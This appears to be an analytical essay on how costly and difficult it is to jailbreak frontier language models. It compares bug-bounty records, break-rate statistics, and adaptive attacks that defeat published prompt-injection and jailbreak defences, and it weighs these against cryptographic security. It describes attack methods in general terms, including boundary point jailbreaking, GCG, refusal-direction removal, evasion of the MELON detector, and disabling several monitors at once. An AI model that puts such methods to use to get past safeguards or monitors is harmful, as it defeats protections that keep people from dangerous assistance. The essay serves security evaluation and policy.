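For each model and domain in which random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of a universal jailbreak. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of candidates work, a search takes 333 candidates on average, but 26% of searches would succeed within the first 100.

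The $14,200 bound is also the same for all four models, whether or not attackers screen their candidates. Under the published formula, it should depend on the price per query and the screening. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, an attacker uses about 8 queries on each instead of 103, which would lower the bound to around $1,100. So $14,200 looks like a common cutoff rather than a separate estimate for each model. The two robust models would still rank above the other two at the lower figure, but FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold spread in cost depends on the higher one.

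A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because of the expense. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop making progress. Queries for boundary point jailbreaking against Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers cost $330, about a fortieth of $14,200. That was an earlier model, and the $330 excludes months of development and the risk of bans. Even so, $14,200 is not an estimate of what it would cost to break Claude Fable 5 by the most effective method.

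### Hours of expert work

Another measure of how hard a model is to break is the time it takes skilled people, who adapt as they go. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. As of December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried.

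Part of the increase arose because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of inventing it. The seven hours also leave out two years of practice. Davies calls time a rough metric, and these figures probably understate how long a newcomer would need.

A model can take less time to break on some topics than its average suggests. One model took around five hours to break on requests about biological misuse but 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful content, because its developer had concentrated on biology. The latest models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours.

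Anthropic has run longer trials with outside participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the first, in which participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the company's classifiers and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version, which refused far fewer harmless requests, for a week. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

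One success in 3,700 hours doesn't necessarily mean much better security than one in seven hours, because the hours aren't comparable. Most of the public participants were presumably not specialists, and they repeated each other's failures. A provider can't learn much from their combined hours about how long a determined expert would take.

### After the release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company reports that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours (ITPro, *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*). If such testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, we can be 95% confident that each one takes them at least 333 hours on average, which would cost more than $33,000 at $100 an hour.

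Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports a total of thousands of hours of testing before launch. The UK institute took part, and neither it nor anyone else had found a universal jailbreak by June 12. By contrast, as of December the institute had broken every system it had tested.

Reports of bypasses still appeared within days of the release. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also argued that bypassing the model's refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers.

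A second report described how researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

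The government lifted the restriction on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that while the restriction was in place, the company confirmed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags routine programming work more often. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so their count of zero applies to the system with this classifier.

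Whether these bypasses count as jailbreaks depends on the definition. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A prompt that gets one of those requests answered has defeated the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic says every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this kind. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it also reports that US government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outsiders took at most a few days to find a bypass, but as of June 30 nobody had reported a universal one.

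### Break rates per attempt

A malicious user may need only one answer, which doesn't require a universal jailbreak. The security start-up Gray Swan keeps a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, of the probability that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows its rates for three models in early December 2026, and the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts if the attempts were independent.

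| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%. These rates don't conflict with the zeros that Timm and colleagues recorded for OpenAI's earlier models, because a prompt that succeeds on a few requests falls far short of the 75% success rate that a universal jailbreak needs.

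Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. If 10% of requests get an answer on 14% of attempts and the rest never do, the average is still 1.4% per attempt, but 50 attempts at a randomly chosen request have only about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer. The provider might also notice the failures and close the account.

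However, an attacker can do better than 51% by learning from failures or by starting with the attacks that have worked most often on similar models. The table's 50-attempt columns are therefore neither upper nor lower limits.

Success in Gray Swan's public contests was uneven across participants. Across 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made only 200 attempts would fail at all of them 0.3% of the time. Yet 74% of participants never succeeded. Many of them probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and choice of target likely explain some of the gap.

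In a November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In an earlier contest on 22 models, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The small drop from 3.4% to 2.8% in the 2026 contest doesn't show that defences have barely improved, because the two contests used different tasks and models.

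### How attacker cost grows with defender spending

A developer wants the attacker's cost to grow faster than its own spending on defence. Suppose the attacker's cost is proportional to *D*ᵏ, where *D* is the developer's spending. With *k* = 2, doubling *D* quadruples the attacker's cost. With *k* = 0.5, the developer has to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost, and an attacker with a growing budget will eventually win.

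*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) examined how robustness changes with model size and computation in models that classify text. Larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that succeeded against it, did help. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from it, but more computation. Increasing the attacker's computation steadily raised the success rate, and for every model tested, attacks scaled better than adversarial training did. The trends suggested that the advantage might shift to the defender with much larger models. Classifying text is simpler than answering open-ended requests, so the scaling rates may not carry over to chat models.

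A developer can also use more computation each time the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues let two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, work for longer before replying. The success rate fell towards zero for many attacks, but not all. Extra reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it can't show whether a request is allowed when the rule is ambiguous, and a jailbreak can exploit that ambiguity.

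In later tests, reasoning again helped but wasn't enough. Timm and colleagues note that models generally become harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, but they still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks when they ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest setting available. They ran the first screen of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting and found none.

General capability explains little of the difference either. In a contest that the UK institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the 40-fold increase in attack time to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training. That fits the finding that individual models had far stronger safeguards for biology than for other subjects.

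Nobody has published the defender's spending and the attacker's cost on the same scale for a commercial model, so the exponent *k* is unknown. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, but doesn't say how this changed the cost of an attack. Spending figures also leave out the effect on honest users, who get more refusals each time Anthropic widens its safety margin. These refusals limit how far a company can widen that margin.

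Defending against one kind of attack can even help another, as Qwen3-4B's extra safety training did with GCG.

### The distance from a cryptographic standard

Cryptographers commonly require that the best known attack take about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations on rented processors, the attack would cost 3.4 × 10²⁰ dollars, which is more than the world economy produces in 3 million years.

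At the same price per operation, $14,200 buys about 2⁷⁴ operations and $58 buys about 2⁶⁶. These conversions make the language models look harder to break than they are, because most of the money is spent running a very large network rather than trying many candidates. Random search needed only 16 (2⁴) candidates on average to break Grok 4.5.

The comparison is even more lopsided on the defender's side. AES, the most widely used cipher, processes each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key requires about 40% more computation but multiplies the work of trying every key by 2¹²⁸, and it doesn't cause the cipher to reject any legitimate messages.

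To get from $14,200 to the cryptographic standard, developers would need to raise the attacker's cost by a factor of about 2⁵⁴. The UK institute saw a 40-fold increase within six months, which is a little over 2⁵. Developers would need about ten more increases of that size, with no improvement in the attacks. Davies expects attacks to keep improving, since in two years of testing, the institute's team answered each advance by the defenders with a more sophisticated attack.

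## Computational security and obscurity

Security researchers say that a defence relies on obscurity if it fails once attackers know its design. Such a defence can lose its value in a day. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can easily change it. This is called Kerckhoffs' principle.

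A defence can satisfy Kerckhoffs and still be weak. For example, a cipher with a published design and a 20-bit key falls to about a million guesses. Four tests together show better whether a defence is secure in the cryptographer's sense:

1. Does it survive the disclosure of everything except a secret that the defender can replace?
2. Does it hold on typical instances, meaning nearly all the models or keys that the defender would produce?
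3. Does it have a security parameter, a number that the defender can raise cheaply to make the attacker's work grow much faster?
4. Does it rest on a stated assumption that outsiders have tried hard to break?

| Defence | Disclosure | Typical instances | Security parameter | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fails once the weights are public | Attacks succeed on most models tested | None known | None |
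| Input and output filters | Published filters fail | Varies between products | None known | None |
| Hidden scores | Survives, but attackers can build their own score | Slows most searches without stopping them | Query limits, which raise the attacker's work only in proportion | None |
| Cryptographic lock | Survives if the key stays secret | Holds for random keys | Key length | Yes, such as the existence of one-way functions |

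Anyone who has a model's weights can run GCG on it or edit out its refusal direction. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the group's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

Model weights make a poor cryptographic key, which weakens the argument a provider might make that Kerckhoffs' principle allows it to hide them on its own servers. A prompt found on one model often works on similar models, whereas cryptographic keys are random, so knowing one doesn't help an attacker find another. Replacing a model can also take months, far longer than replacing a key. Finally, an attacker gets some information about how the model behaves from every reply, but learns nothing useful about a good cipher's key from its output.

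Hiding a model's output probabilities doesn't depend on a secret design, but attackers can get around it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how boundary point jailbreaking builds a score from yes-or-no answers. The attack starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the system always blocks, and adds random distortion to them until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through as the score, changes the attack text to raise it, then gradually removes the distortion.

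Cryptographic locks pass all four tests, but they protect a behaviour that only a key should trigger, which is a different task from deciding which requests to refuse.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

A weak test can make an obscure defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted at a leading conference that year, all meant to resist attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

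Suppose a defence rounds every pixel before the classifier processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. Adversarial images still exist, and the attacker can find them by computing the classifier's output with the rounding but leaving the rounding out when computing the derivative. The rounded image is close to the original, so this derivative is accurate enough to guide the search.

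Athalye and colleagues had a method for each of the other two ways of hiding gradients. If a defence transforms the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random transformations. If the defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the repetition.

Four of the seven defences, tested on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack. A classifier trained on fresh adversarial images kept 47% accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that its gradients were hidden.

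They also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient. For instance, something is wrong with the test if random search finds adversarial images that a gradient attack misses, or if an attacker who can change the image without limit still sometimes fails. Other researchers then began to treat a defence without these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a defence can show none of the signs and still depend on hidden gradients.

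### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They attacked 12 recent defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, using a method suited to each. The automated attacks generated prompts, scored the results and used the scores to generate better prompts. Some used gradients, others trained an attacker language model with reinforcement learning, and others used a genetic algorithm with mutations generated by a language model. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

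| Type of defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta-SecAlign 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor above 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's.

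A defence can depend heavily on obscurity, as the results for MELON show. MELON detects harmful instructions hidden in the data that a model reads. It runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions both times, the data must have caused them. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95%. Disclosure cut the share of attacks that MELON stopped from 24% to 5%.

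Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed mainly against jailbreaks. Most of the others defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for its user. These defences also came mostly from academic papers, while a large provider combines several safeguards and monitors user accounts. But Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters failed to stop their attacks. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

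Automated attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. On a subset of the tests, the genetic algorithm succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case.

### What has held up since

No published study appears to show a defence surviving attacks of this kind by outsiders who knew its full design, though some commercial systems have come closer. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak of its newest classifiers in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute published an attack called boundary point jailbreaking. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

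Claude Fable 5 has the best record but still had narrower weaknesses. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer tasks within days.

GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood the fixed attacks in the July test by Timm and colleagues. However, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

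### The economic case

Most everyday security has no mathematical proof. Manufacturers sell safes that resist an expert with power tools for 15 or 30 minutes, which is enough if an alarm brings guards sooner. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. Attackers have limited budgets and choose the attack with the best return, so a defender can do without perfect robustness if an attack costs more than its result is worth.

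Gleave's change of mind is strong evidence for this view, because he worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and thought the problem was unsolvable for most of that time. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders who use the right technology now have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help with a harmful request over many turns. The attacker has to make the model understand the harmful goal and keep helping for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing, whereas a single imperceptible change can fool an image classifier. Gleave adds that even a jailbroken model usually discusses the harmful task openly in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it.

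Length helps the defender because a longer answer gives a monitor more chances to catch it. Suppose a harmful answer has 20 passages and a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the whole answer gets through with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if a trick that hides one passage hides them all, the probability is 80%. Gleave worries about this kind of correlation. Some providers save computing power by having their monitors read the model's activations, so an attack that disrupts those activations could disable several safeguards at once.

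Providers can also make failed attempts expensive. Gleave considers account bans weak at present, because resellers supply new accounts cheaply. He proposes a minimum deposit, which doesn't require users to prove their identity. Boundary point jailbreaking, for example, might use up 6,600 accounts. If the provider kept the balance of banned accounts, a $100 deposit would add $660,000 to the cost of such an attack. Honest customers would lose nothing, since they could spend their deposits.

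Patching shortens the time an attacker can use a jailbreak. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models. If the provider notices the attack and blocks it within a day, the expert gets at most a day of use from those weeks of work.

A jailbroken model may also be less useful to an attacker than one that was never trained to refuse. Researchers at ETH Zurich jailbroke a model that had been trained to refuse mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell by up to 92%. Later work at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models, and Gleave advises against relying on such a loss.

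This argument is strong for hosted models and ordinary criminals. It is weaker when many attackers can share the cost, since a universal jailbreak that costs $100,000 to find would cost 1,000 buyers only $100 each. An attacker who uses a jailbreak rarely and keeps it secret may also avoid detection. Gleave expects jailbreaks to become valuable assets, like undisclosed software flaws. He is much less optimistic about open-weight models, where there is no account to ban, and about work such as cybersecurity, where honest and malicious requests look alike.

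The economic measures also lack a security parameter. Doubling the deposit only doubles what an attacker loses on each account. A cheaper attack can cancel years of such increases, and a provider cannot rule one out.

### Does a patch remove a class or an example?

Correcting a faulty line of code removes the flaw for every input that reached it, whereas developers usually patch a jailbreak by retraining the model or a filter on examples and hoping that it will recognise similar prompts too. Anthropic says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

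A patch that generalises slows attackers far more than one that blocks a single attack. Suppose that 300,000 of 100 million possible combinations of known tricks work, so an attacker choosing at random needs about 333 tries on average. Blocking one combination leaves 299,999 and barely changes that average. But if a patch disables a trick found in 90% of the working combinations, only 30,000 remain and the average rises to about 3,333 tries. Six patches that each removed 90% of the remaining working combinations would probably leave none, although attackers could still invent new tricks.

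Experts disagree about which case is typical. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

The published results give some support to both. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow, and reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers must therefore have blocked many prompts that were not in their training data. But in Nasr and colleagues' study, the three defences trained on known attacks failed against new ones almost every time. The researchers compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks throughout training did help image classifiers, but only against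 the kinds of attack included in the training.

Patches probably remove groups of similar prompts without covering methods the developer hasn't seen. For example, the classifier Anthropic added after Amazon's report worked against the reported technique, but that doesn't show how much harder it became to find a different one. To measure this, testers would have to run the same search before and after the patch and compare how much effort it took to find the next technique that worked.

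### What disclosure rules and severity scales assume

Disclosure rules in software security assume that patches work. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a few months to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has managed this process since 1988. Publishing after the fix does little harm to anyone who has installed the patch, and other companies can learn from the mistake.

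If a patch blocks only the reported prompt, publishing the method helps attackers find variants that still work. The provider then has a reason to keep even old jailbreaks secret, and so to rely on obscurity. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to biological and other mass-casualty weapons forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that such rules mainly protect the company's reputation. They propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs private but be allowed to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want an independent body to publish how long each provider takes to fix jailbreaks.

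Anthropic already has looser rules for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. The proposed scale grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria measure how dangerous a jailbreak is when it is graded, but not how many similar prompts would survive a patch.

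An earlier draft scale from Anthropic and its partners, for cybersecurity only, treats quick patching as the normal case. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up scores for the capability gained, the number of tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. They may then raise the level if no fix is likely soon.

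The draft also treats secrecy and difficulty as equivalent. A jailbreak scores zero on how easily attackers can obtain it if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. But a confidential prompt can leak overnight, and its score would then jump to the maximum even though the model hadn't changed. The score may be reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of the model's robustness.

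### Cryptography wears out too

Cryptographic defences also get weaker over time. In RSA, a widely used encryption system, the public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. The record then rose to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896, as Ivezic reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the 896-bit record with Claude's help. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

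An 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, by the usual formula for the best known factoring method. RSA's users had prepared for such progress by choosing much longer keys, commonly 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the record, estimates that a 2,048-bit number is 35 billion times harder to factor than an 896-bit one. Factoring it would take about a trillion processor-years at the speed of the September record. The work of decrypting a message with simple arithmetic grows with the cube of the key length, so an honest user does only about 12 times as much work with a 2,048-bit key as with an 896-bit one.

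An AI developer has no number like this to raise when someone finds a better attack. It can add training, filters and monitoring, but nobody knows how much these will increase the attacker's work.

Longer keys help only while the underlying assumption holds. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring, using far less computation than earlier attacks. In November, a rumour spread that an AI company could factor large numbers in polynomial time. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) says the likely source was six AI-generated papers from Google. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger pointed out that these papers only proved how long an existing method takes, and didn't change the recommended key lengths. If the rumour had been true, doubling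 a key's length might have multiplied the attacker's work by about eight instead of by billions, and RSA's users would have had to switch to a system based on a different problem.
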